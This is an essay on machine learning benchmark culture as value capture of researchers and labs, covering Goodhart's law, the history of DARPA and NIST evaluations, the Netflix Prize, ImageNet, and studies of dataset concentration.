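# Benchmark Culture in Machine Learning as Value Capture of Researchers and Labs

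## What is value capture, and how could a benchmark cause it?

In philosophy, value capture happens when a simplified outside measure of something a person cares about, such as a ranking or a daily step count, comes to dominate how that person decides what to do (C. Thi Nguyen, *Value Capture*, 2024). Machine learning researchers, who develop programs that learn tasks from examples, compare their methods mostly by running them on shared tests, called benchmarks, and ranking the scores. Whether benchmarks have captured the values of these researchers, and of the labs that build AI models, is an open question. If they have, that could affect what the models turn out to be good at.

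An invented but ordinary case illustrates the worry. A student takes up language research because she wants to know how people understand a sentence they have never heard before, and whether a machine could do the same. Six years later she works in the field, and her papers include tables that compare methods on several tests, with the best score on each test in bold by convention. She still says she does research to understand language. But when she spends a month changing how her model handles pronouns, she judges the month by whether her score on one test is now bold. If it isn't, she considers the month wasted, whatever she learned about pronouns.

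### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that fixes what the model has to predict from a given input, a dataset in two parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Researchers train their models however they like on one part of the data, the training set, and score them on the other, the test set. They keep the two separate because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. The metric turns the model's answers on the test set into one number, such as the percentage it got right. The leaderboard ranks models by that number, and researchers call the best result the state of the art, or SOTA. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community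 of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is the textbook case. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier got 12.0% of the test digits wrong, and the best entry, a combination of neural networks, got 0.7% wrong. Current methods get about 0.13% wrong, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

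The arithmetic is easiest to follow on something smaller. Suppose the task is to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, and the test set holds 100 such pairs. Model A gets 81 right and Model B gets 84. To compute a model's error, give each item a 0 for a right answer and a 1 for a wrong one, add these up and divide by the number of items:

error(A) = 19 / 100 = 0.19
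error(B) = 16 / 100 = 0.16

Model B is the new state of the art, and its 84 goes into the table in bold. But its three-point lead may mean very little, and the bold type doesn't show whether it does. If both models got the same 76 pairs right and the same 11 wrong, the whole difference comes from the 13 pairs on which they disagree, of which B got eight right and A five. Two models of equal skill would split 13 such pairs at least that far in B's favour about 29% of the time, as often as a fair coin lands heads eight or more times in 13 throws.

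Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a test score to support a claim about new examples of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), drawn independently from a single population, and numerous, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. A hundred pairs are too few to separate A from B, and even a million would only support a claim about pairs like these. The claim that Model B *understands English* better than Model A is much larger, and needs further assumptions about how the test relates to understanding. People easily slide from the first claim to the second, partly because of how tests are named. One influential collection of language tasks is called General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), so a researcher who wants to study language understanding finds a score already labelled with that name.

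### Nguyen's definition

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when three things hold together:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit expression of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. That expression, in unmodified form, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the domain concerned.

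The researcher in the opening case fits the definition of value capture. Her curiosity about language is hard to put into words, the leaderboard gives her a clear, simple version of it, and she judges whether a month went well by the bold number.

Value capture can happen with a person's consent. Many people buy a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, precisely because they want the count to motivate them, and if it does, that is still value capture. It can also happen to someone whose values are still unformed. A person who is working out what she wants from a career can adopt a ready-made target instead, and Nguyen counts this as value capture too, along with cases in which a metric replaces a value somebody already held. In a field that people enter as students, adopting a ready-made target may well be the more common route.

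Much metric use falls outside the definition of value capture. Nguyen describes wanting to be healthy in a sense that is hard to express, something like feeling capable and at home in one's body. That is hard to use as a rule on a busy day, so he might aim for a step count instead. After a few months he asks whether the steps have made him feel better, and then keeps, adjusts or drops the target. On any given day, this controlled use of a proxy looks exactly like capture. The difference is that the person still judges the proxy by the richer value, as shown by their checking one against the other from time to time.

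Value capture takes two forms. In wholesale capture, the agent's account of her own values changes: someone who chose a career for joy now cares about the money and will say so. In application capture, her account stays the same, but she comes to apply those values through the metric. Nguyen's example is an academic who would at any age describe her aims as truth, wisdom and understanding, but who now judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and writes more articles like the ones that did well. The language researcher is also a case of application capture. This form is harder to detect because a survey of her values would show nothing wrong.

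Groups can undergo value capture too. Nguyen's example, taken from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index issued it with a long report explaining that quality of life has many dimensions and that a single ranking grossly oversimplifies it. According to Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became deeply invested in their rank, although it brought no concrete reward. Nguyen has seen the same thing at a smaller scale, in meetings where everyone agrees that they care most about fostering curiosity and then decides by whatever clear metric is available. An AI lab could likewise be captured by a metric that many of its staff privately doubt.

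### Law schools: administrators and students

Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how the *US News and World Report* rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, they report, law schools pursued different missions. Some trained legal scholars, some supplied lawyers to corporate firms, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to find out what each school was like, which made many of them ask themselves what they wanted a legal education for. The ranking formula gives most weight to the entering class's grades and admission test scores and to the graduates' employment rate. Schools that put their effort into anything else tended to fall in the rankings, and their donations and applications then dropped sharply. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

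Nguyen points out that the administrators who chased rankings at the expense of their school's mission may not have changed their values. They were responding to bad incentives. A dean could believe in the old mission, regret its loss and still chase the ranking, because otherwise the school would lose its students.

According to Espeland and Sauder, most students seemed to care about the ranking directly. They took it for granted that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the rankings determined which school that was. Nguyen regards this as a clear case of value capture. Some applicants instead had a strategic reason to care about rank, since employers look at it. For example, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform might use the rankings to find a school prestigious enough to give her influence, and still trade some prestige for a school that teaches activism.

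As he reports it, the evidence about students comes from their online discussions. This evidence is weaker than he allows, since people who debate admissions online may be unusually attached to rankings, and someone who writes only about rank may be thinking about employers. The distinction between deans and students still holds. Both groups helped to narrow legal education in the same way, but for different reasons, and they would respond to different remedies. A change in what donors reward would free the deans at once, while the students would first have to work out what they wanted.

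### Why a score is tempting

An agent could treat metrics as what Nguyen calls the trade language of bureaucracies and keep them out of its own thinking. He gives several reasons why people often fail to do this. Psychologists have found that people tend to trust what they can process easily, and numbers are easy to process. A standardised number is also easier to defend to others than a private sense of what is interesting. Finally, clear targets are pleasant to pursue. Games are enjoyable partly because players know exactly what to aim for and how well they are doing, and metrics bring some of that relief to work.

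Value capture can happen without anyone ordering it. Nguyen's field, philosophy, has rankings of journals and departments, and 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his book of the same name, recounts how he absorbed them. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked as if they mattered, and in time he assumed that success in philosophy meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession, and then he abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity.

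Benchmarks have these attractions to an unusual degree. They give fast feedback. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church on speech researchers who at first objected to a funder testing them twice a year and ended up testing themselves every hour. Benchmarks also make work easy to justify. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" in machine learning under which a new algorithm is judged largely by whether it beats the state of the art. And people can compare scores without knowing anything about the subject. A team with the best result in Chinese-to-English translation may mention, almost with pride, that none of its members speaks Chinese. This is a respectable thing to point out, because it means the team cannot have tuned its method by hand to the quirks of the language. But unless the team brings in someone who reads Chinese, it has no way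 to check whether a high score means a good translation.

All of this makes value capture easy, but it doesn't show that capture has happened. Nguyen says the Fitbit invites capture but does not force it, and the same is true of a leaderboard.

### The harm, and when it is worth it

Explaining what is wrong with value capture is surprisingly hard, because everyone gets values from other people, such as parents, teachers and friends, and many captured people chose their metric freely. Nguyen considers whether capture violates autonomy but remains undecided. He argues instead that values work better when an agent has adjusted them to its own circumstances, and that an agent that takes them ready-made skips this step.

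Nguyen borrows the mechanism from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. People try out a goal for a while, and feelings such as interest, satisfaction, boredom and dread suggest whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do. It made him miserable. He switched to climbing elegant routes with as much control as he could, and began to come home restored. If he had treated advancing up the scale as the whole point of climbing, he would have had no reason to change his aim. Groups adjust their values in a similar way. Improvisational comedians, for example, have learned to accept every suggestion a partner makes, which works on stage but would go very badly in a philosophy seminar.

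Nguyen thinks even a better metric would be a poor thing to adopt as a personal value, because the features that make a metric useful to an institution also make it rigid. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can administer land in acres, but it learns much less from them about what the land is worth to the people living on it. A benchmark score is like an acre in this respect. Teams that have never met can compare their scores, but only if none of them changes the test to suit its own question.

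Nguyen calls value capture a trade between efficiency and fit, and says the gain in efficiency is sometimes worth the loss of fit. Efforts to reduce carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates work better when a great many people pursue one precise target, but people gain little from agreeing this way on what they value in fitness or music.

Machine learning arguably belongs with the vaccines. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a leading theorist of benchmarks, accepts most of the standard complaints about them but insists that competition on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. If he is right, the field has gained a lot from a shared target, but not necessarily from value capture. Researchers have to pursue the score for the competition to work, but they can still care about other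 things. Nguyen recommends a similar approach called value federalism, in which people accept a standard target within the collective effort that needs one and don't let it change their other values. A defender of capture would have to add that people try harder for a goal they have made their own. People buy step counters for this reason, so the claim may be true.

### How Goodhart's law differs

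Goodhart's law is probably the most familiar idea about metrics. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, which says that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it as a means of control. The more common version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later restatement. A University of Cambridge page about the law credits that version to Marilyn Strathern, following Hoskin.

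Goodhart had monetary policy in mind. The money supply had a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when policymakers tried to steer the economy by targeting the money supply. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, argues that the popular version of the law leaves out that it applies only to proxies, measures that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. Test scores are proxies. A thermostat, by contrast, targets the same room temperature it measures, and its reading stays just as accurate. Even for proxies, the law describes a tendency, and Manheim and Garrabrant show that it covers several distinct ways a metric can fail.

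Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops tracking its object, while value capture describes an agent that stops caring about the object or stops consulting it. *Value capture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Nguyen's paper, notes that he never mentions the law and explains the difference using karma, the forum's voting points. A writer who wants to write well and uses karma as a rough guide may make the posts worse by chasing it. If the writer comes to want karma for its own sake, the goal itself has changed, and worse posts no longer count as a failure.

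Value capture and a metric's loss of accuracy can each occur without the other. The law school deans made the rankings a worse measure of whatever educational quality they once reflected, but their own values may not have changed. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday whose wristbands counted steps accurately, but who cancelled dinners and skipped the opera because they had not reached their daily step goals. So we cannot determine whether researchers are captured by checking whether benchmark scores still track ability.

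Value capture and proxy drift make each other worse. Someone who keeps control over a proxy will sooner or later notice that it has drifted from what it was meant to measure, and will change it. A captured agent no longer makes that check, so the drift can last longer.

### Four relations to a score

A researcher or lab that works hard to raise a score may relate to it in any of four ways. Three are Nguyen's categories: controlled use, application capture and wholesale capture. The fourth, which can be called strategic compliance, is pursuing a metric for the rewards attached to it without adopting it as one's own goal, as the deans he describes were doing.

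| Relation | What the agent is after | If the score stops tracking the richer value | If the rewards for the score disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled use | The richer value | Notices in time, and changes or drops the score | Keeps using the score for as long as it helps |
| Strategic compliance | The rewards: publication, jobs, funding | May well notice, and carries on | Stops |
| Application capture | The richer value in words, the score in practice | Tends not to notice, because the score is how it checks | Carries on |
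| Wholesale capture | The score | Does not regard this as a loss | Carries on |

All four usually produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart by counting papers that claim a new state of the art. The two right-hand columns describe situations in which the behaviour differs, though these are rarely clear-cut. Governments that chase a higher rank in the Human Development Index with no money at stake look captured, but a high rank brings prestige, which is a reward. Agents also move from one row to another without deciding to. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten about that larger goal.

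## How did test scores become the field's measure of success?

Before the late 1980s, most researchers in computer speech and language worked without benchmarks. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. The best account of how people judged work instead comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), for which Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to work with human language.

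The senior interviewees remembered a community centred on a few American institutions and so small that everyone at a conference knew everyone else. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds American military research, supported it with what one of them called "patient money", grants that required no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers showed their systems in small "toy" demonstrations. The audience judged these by eye and was impressed when a machine did something no machine had done before. One interviewee described the field as "higher trust". People didn't need a standard test because they knew one another and could ask around.

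Researchers couldn't tell which of two methods was better if each lab had tested its own method on its own data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes an early attempt to fix this. Around 1960, several American labs were building programs to read handwriting. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky ran the same method on the Bell Labs characters, it recognised 19.6%. Bledsoe later trained his method on 40 of the 50 writers and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

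Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard, and said a formal one should be better thought out. Other labs adopted it anyway and, according to Orr and Kang, overlooked its limits, much as governments ignored the long report that came with the Human Development Index.

### A sponsor that wanted numbers

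In the 1960s, DARPA gave AI labs millions of dollars with few conditions, but its patience depended on results, and researchers promised more than they could deliver. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of an artificial visual system in one summer. John Pierce, a vice president of Bell Labs, wrote that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Funding for AI dried up in the 1970s.

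In 1986, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding for speech recognition research. His approach, now known as the Common Task Framework, defined each task in detail, gave every lab the same data and set a numerical measure of success in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral body, prepared the data and ran the evaluations.

Scores would appeal to a sponsor because an official who cannot follow the research can still read a chart of error rates. Without them, he has to rely on what the researchers tell him, which DARPA had done before and regretted. Church, quoted in *Datasets*, says the scheme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and that its charts of progress also helped sell the programme to its funders. Scores thus entered the field as a way for outsiders to hold researchers to account. Church and Hestness add that no other sort of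 programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. If they are right, anyone who regrets the loss of the older culture has to consider that the alternative to scores in 1986 was no funding at all.

The programme's best-known product was TIMIT, a set of recordings named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences, such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. The disc specified which recordings were for training and which were for testing. Two labs could then, without coordinating, attribute a difference in their error rates to their methods, because neither had picked easier speakers. But the comparison covered only these speakers, most of whom worked for Texas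 Instruments and 70% of whom were men.

Many researchers disliked the new system of testing. Orr and Kang quote the complaint that it was like being back in first grade, being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. Some people in government doubted that testing could help at all, since measuring progress on an impossible task would not make it possible.

But these researchers were soon testing themselves every hour, on recordings that each lab could set aside and score itself. A researcher would change one part of a speech recogniser, run it on those recordings, keep the change if it made fewer errors, and then try another. People in the field call this hill climbing. An official test every six months shows a sponsor whether a lab has improved, but it is far too slow for a researcher deciding whether to keep that afternoon's change. Scores available within the hour could guide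 the work.

Some labs joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. Taking part let them compare themselves with other labs and gave them a place in a lively community, which Church thinks was the main attraction. A lab could want those things and still use the score as a tool, so joining without funding may not be the early sign of value capture that it looks like.

Benchmarks also spread where no sponsor demanded them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. *Datasets* quotes the machine learning researcher Pat Langley, who recalls that other researchers quickly adopted the collection because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones.

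### From the Penn Treebank to ImageNet

Research on written language took longer to change. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), a report on a December 1988 meeting, found little agreement in the field about training sets and test sets. Even groups that tried to evaluate their own systems often compared them only with earlier versions.

In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with hand-marked grammatical structure, gave researchers a common target. Someone published the first results on it, and then "the climb started", as one of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees put it. Some interviewees thought this happened because people arriving from statistics and machine learning brought their habits with them. Others thought the field had outgrown its old way of tracking progress, which relied on everyone knowing each other. The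 number of authors publishing at the main computational linguistics venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

Funders then made scores matter more. One interviewee attributed much of this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. The interviewee said that the agency had paid for crazy ideas that might turn out to be breakthroughs before Tether arrived, but wanted to see metrics every year under him. This is one person's memory, and others named Wayne and another programme manager, J. Allen Sears. Wayne's programme was already 15 years old by then, so Tether can at most have extended a well-established practice. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, was already looking back on long-running DARPA evaluations. She reported the claim that they had significantly raised performance, and observed that such controlled laboratory tests rested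 on very strong assumptions.

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, took over the sponsor's role. It offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings and withheld about three million more. Half of the withheld ratings were used to score a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other half decided the winner, so that nobody could win by tuning a model to the leaderboard. *Datasets* counts 5,169 teams and 44,014 submissions. Orr and Kang put the number of teams at about 40,000, perhaps because they include teams that signed up but never submitted anything. In the last hours, contestants kept refreshing the leaderboard to check their rank.

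The winning team passed the 10% mark in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the full winning system, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running such a complicated system. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people actually watched, which mattered more to the business than how they would rate a DVD. The company treated the score as a proxy and dropped it when it stopped being useful, while the contestants, whatever they cared about privately, had spent nearly three years on it. The contest did lead researchers to value matrix factorisation, a way of predicting ratings from a few hidden traits of viewers and films, which others had proposed for film recommendation in 1998 without attracting much notice.

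ImageNet had an even larger effect. It is a huge collection of photographs whose subjects about 49,000 online workers labelled. From 2010 to 2017 its creators and their colleagues ran a yearly competition on part of it, in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, had been out of favour for years, but the result led much of the computer vision field to adopt them.

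The 2012 ImageNet result is often cited as the best case for benchmarks because a clear score overcame a prejudice against neural networks that argument had failed to shift, but earlier benchmarks had helped create that prejudice. According to *Datasets*, interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s partly because a rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well on the digit recognition tests of the time. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also blamed the long neglect of neural networks on funders who would not support ideas that scored poorly at first. Benchmarks had opposite effects in the two periods largely because researchers were using different tests. This does not settle whether the later gains on ImageNet were real.

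### What NLP researchers say about benchmarks

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed their 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, for about an hour each. They recruited partly by asking interviewees to suggest others, and chose candidates who varied in career stage, workplace and research area. About 69% worked in universities and 31% in industry. Each interview began with how the field had changed since the person entered it. The team then labelled passages of the transcripts by theme. To keep the labels consistent, an author who had not attended the interview applied an agreed set of labels to each transcript, and the group revised the set at weekly meetings.

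The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether benchmarks had been good for the field. Some missed the old appetite for risk, while others were glad it was gone. One said that comparing results on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and several credited measurement with finally getting the field to abandon techniques that people admired for their elegance but that worked badly.

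The interviewees were closer to agreement about the present. Many still considered benchmarks necessary, and nearly all considered them increasingly insufficient. In their view, a better benchmark score is the only kind of result that researchers don't have to justify to reviewers, the fellow researchers who decide which papers a conference accepts. Someone who reports a discovery about how a model handles pronouns, for example, has to persuade reviewers that it matters. One interviewee said a typical paper's immediate goal had to be "another 2%" and the boldface entry in the table, which marks the best score.

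Many of the same people looked down on this work. One mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "push numbers" and was happy to leave that to graduate students. Others recalled taking on safe, obvious projects early in their careers as a hedge against riskier ones. Another, asked which of their own papers were the obvious kind, joked that one could just sort them from most to least cited. People who talk like this have not fully adopted the score as their own measure of success, and they sound more like the law school deans than the applicants.

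The sample may exaggerate that distance. Everyone in it had at least three publications in the field, so it left out most beginners and people who gave up early. Most interviewees were at North American institutions. An established researcher can find number-pushing dull without much risk to their career. An hour of reflection with a sympathetic colleague also encourages people to state their higher aims, and someone subject to application capture would state them too. The interviews are much better evidence of what reviewers reward, which the interviewees had seen both as authors and as reviewers.

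### The iron rule

The field's "iron rule" got its name from Hardt, who adapted it from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Strevens holds that modern science works because scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests, whatever led them to their views. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests made for humans, summarises Hardt's version as accepting any approach that improves performance on the benchmark. An idea may come from a theory of the brain, a hunch or a month of blind trial and error, and its origin doesn't affect how it is judged.

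The rule made personal reputation matter less. The contestant who usually gets the credit for matrix factorisation in the Netflix Prize used the pseudonym Simon Funk. In a field that ran on everybody knowing everybody, an unknown person would probably have changed few minds, but the leaderboard showed that the method worked. Elegance also mattered less, since an elegant method with a worse score now needed a defence. The rule also gave researchers a common measure to use in disputes. Without benchmarks, according to *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), researchers "are reduced to rhetorical argument and incomparable anecdotes". Bledsoe and Browning's 78.4%, for example, could not be compared with other results until someone else ran their method on shared data.

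Other sciences have since taken up the practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis as the first for benchmark-driven research. Jumper and Hassabis's models, which predict the shapes of proteins, had far outperformed every earlier method in a contest that biologists have run since 1994.

The rule is less strict than "iron" suggests. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge work by its ideas, says researchers judge it by benchmark numbers or formal guarantees, so a paper can also succeed with a good theorem. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also described a recurring cycle. After a new method appears, a wave of papers applies it to one benchmark after another. Once the easy gains run out, papers on the method's flaws, biases or inner workings become more prominent.

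The rule is also narrower than its name suggests, since it only settles which claims the community accepts. But it makes other kinds of judgement easy to neglect. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* observes that careless use of scores gives researchers "implicit permission" to skip measuring anything outside a single dataset.

### Scores at the launch

Until about 2020, most benchmark results appeared in research papers. Researchers usually trained their models on the same public data, and other academics reviewed the claims. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, disrupted this system. A single model could attempt almost any task someone could describe, and strong models quickly mastered new tests. People interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues contrasted part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as parts of speech, such as nouns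 or verbs), which had occupied the field for about 20 years, with recent benchmarks that models "solved" within a few years or even months.

Building the strongest models soon cost more than most universities could pay, so companies produced the top scores and announced them with their products. Orr and Kang report that when Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023, the accompanying paper covered more than 50 benchmarks, and Google claimed the state of the art on 30 of them. Google also claimed the first score above human performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hardt writes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology executives now recite their company's MMLU score in presentations to shareholders.

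Academics saw the change in the reviews their papers received. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues remembered when everyone knew that Google's system was more accurate because it drew on the entire internet, and nobody expected a university paper to match it. The interviewee said that reviewers now expect university papers to match such systems.

These launches kept the tables and bold type of the older practice but lost some of the controls that Wayne had built in. TIMIT gave every lab the same training recordings, but companies that train on web text seldom disclose exactly what text they used. Hardt points out that a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Google's team acknowledged that benchmark questions might have been in the training data. Shareholders at a product launch know as little about the research as DARPA's officials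 did in 1986, and have as much reason to want a number they can trust. NIST ran the test for those officials, but Google reported Gemini's scores itself.

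## Which aims does competition for scores push aside?

Most benchmarks measure accuracy, but the people who build models usually have other aims too. They may want to understand why a method works, serve a particular group of people, keep costs down, make a system robust to changing conditions, or try an idea that might fail. Competition for scores could push any of these aims aside, but the evidence that it has is much stronger for some than for others.

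Researchers use "SOTA-chasing" as a disparaging term for publishing a new best score that teaches the field little. Hardly anyone defends the practice, but it persists partly because of how conferences choose papers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for getting into the main machine learning conferences, although it was never enough by itself. Around 2021, the main computational linguistics conferences moved to a reviewing system that no longer relied on specialists in each area to match papers with reviewers. This probably sent more papers to reviewers who could judge little besides a table of scores.

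Shared tests don't have to work this way. Participants in the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems, sign a form that forbids them from advertising their results, though some find it hard to resist boasting.

### Understanding why a method works

For their history of AI research up to 2021, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who introduced benchmarking at DARPA and NIST and researchers who invented widely used algorithms. In their account, machine learning researchers of the 1990s and 2000s cared most about accuracy but also judged methods by theory. One influential theory, probably approximately correct learning, concerns how many examples and how much computing time an algorithm needs before it is very likely to be nearly right. According to another, statistical learning theory, a model's success on new examples depends partly on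 keeping the model simple.

The large neural networks that took over after 2012 fit these theories badly, because they are far from simple and making them larger tends to improve their predictions. At the NeurIPS conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize for work they had published ten years earlier. They recalled the "rigor police" who had once kept them honest about the limits of their algorithm, and they compared the new research on neural networks to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied furiously that avoiding methods that work better, just because nobody has a theory of them yet, is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

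LeCun argued that results mattered more than theory, though he did not deny that theory had fallen behind. François Chollet, a prominent developer of deep learning software, told Koch and Peterson that people in the field are "not doing science" but engineering. Someone who wants to build things that work loses little when the field concentrates on accuracy. This focus hurts people who joined the field to find an explanation, such as the student who wanted to know how people understand new sentences.

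*Position*, a 2026 paper by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez that calls for the field to judge work by its ideas, describes how a method can score higher without being explained. Suppose a team changes a model's design and its training data together, and the score rises by two points. The new design may have added three points while the new data subtracted one, or the data may have produced the whole gain. The team can publish either way, so it has little reason to run experiments that would separate the two effects. Many papers do include ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time and measure how far the score falls. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that these often test no hypothesis about why the part matters, which leaves later researchers with little to build on.

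It is hard to say how far competition for scores has pushed understanding aside. *Position*, a September 2026 paper on verifying research results, reports that among papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, the share on topics that call for experiments, rather than more theoretical topics, rose significantly. This fits the complaint that theory has declined, but it doesn't show that researchers explain less than they used to, because they also run experiments to find out why something works.

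### Cost and robustness

Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. There, a method that reached 90% accuracy after 1,000 examples looked much better than one that needed 50,000. The two would tie in a table that lists only accuracy, and Koch and Peterson report that such tables have largely replaced learning curves.

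A ranking by accuracy can therefore mislead the people who have to pay for a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2020 that only accuracy counts on a leaderboard, while a model's value to a user also depends on its cost and size. Take an invented charity that receives 10,000 messages a month and wants a model to sort them by topic. Model A sorts 92% of them correctly and costs £600 a month to run. Model B sorts 90% correctly and costs £100. A volunteer has to fix each mistake, which takes time worth about £1. The charity's total monthly cost is the running cost plus the cost of the mistakes:

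Model A: £600 + (800 × £1) = £1,400
Model B: £100 + (1,000 × £1) = £1,100

The charity should choose Model B, even though Model A leads the leaderboard. Model A makes 200 fewer mistakes for an extra £500, so it is worth the money only to someone who loses more than £2.50 on each mistake. A hospital sorting urgent messages might lose far more than that, in which case it should pay for Model A. Size could also matter, because if Model B is small enough to run on the charity's own computer, private messages can stay in the office.

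People can make efficiency part of the competition by building benchmarks for it. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) credit the Long Range Arena benchmark with prompting new ideas for making Transformers, the neural network design behind most large language models, more efficient on long inputs. Researchers have also built benchmarks for robustness. Several variants of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the 2012 breakthrough, test how well image classifiers cope with unusual or degraded pictures. Of the aims discussed here, robustness has the weakest evidence of decline. A model with a high score may well be fragile, but that doesn't tell us whether researchers would have worked harder on robustness without the competition.

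### Whose needs the tests reflect

A score helps someone choose a model only if the test resembles what they need the model to do. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers use, based on the June 2021 contents of Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and results. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Their main analysis covered 133 tasks and 26,691 papers, which used datasets 49,008 times in total.

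For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. Their version, which includes a correction for small samples, is equivalent to:

G = (sum of the differences in use between every pair of datasets) / ((number of datasets − 1) × total uses)

For example, suppose researchers on a task use one dataset seven times, another twice and a third once. The differences between pairs of counts are 5, 6 and 1, so G = 12 / (2 × 10) = 0.60. The median across real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in NLP, where even its direction depended on the statistical model they used.

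Researchers had plenty of other datasets to choose from. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made for that task, yet researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers tested their models on a dataset made for that task. Datasets from just twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Google and Microsoft, accounted for more than half of all uses in the catalogue. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) also reports that the most popular 10% of NLP datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others, but it drew on the same catalogue, so it does not independently confirm the concentration.

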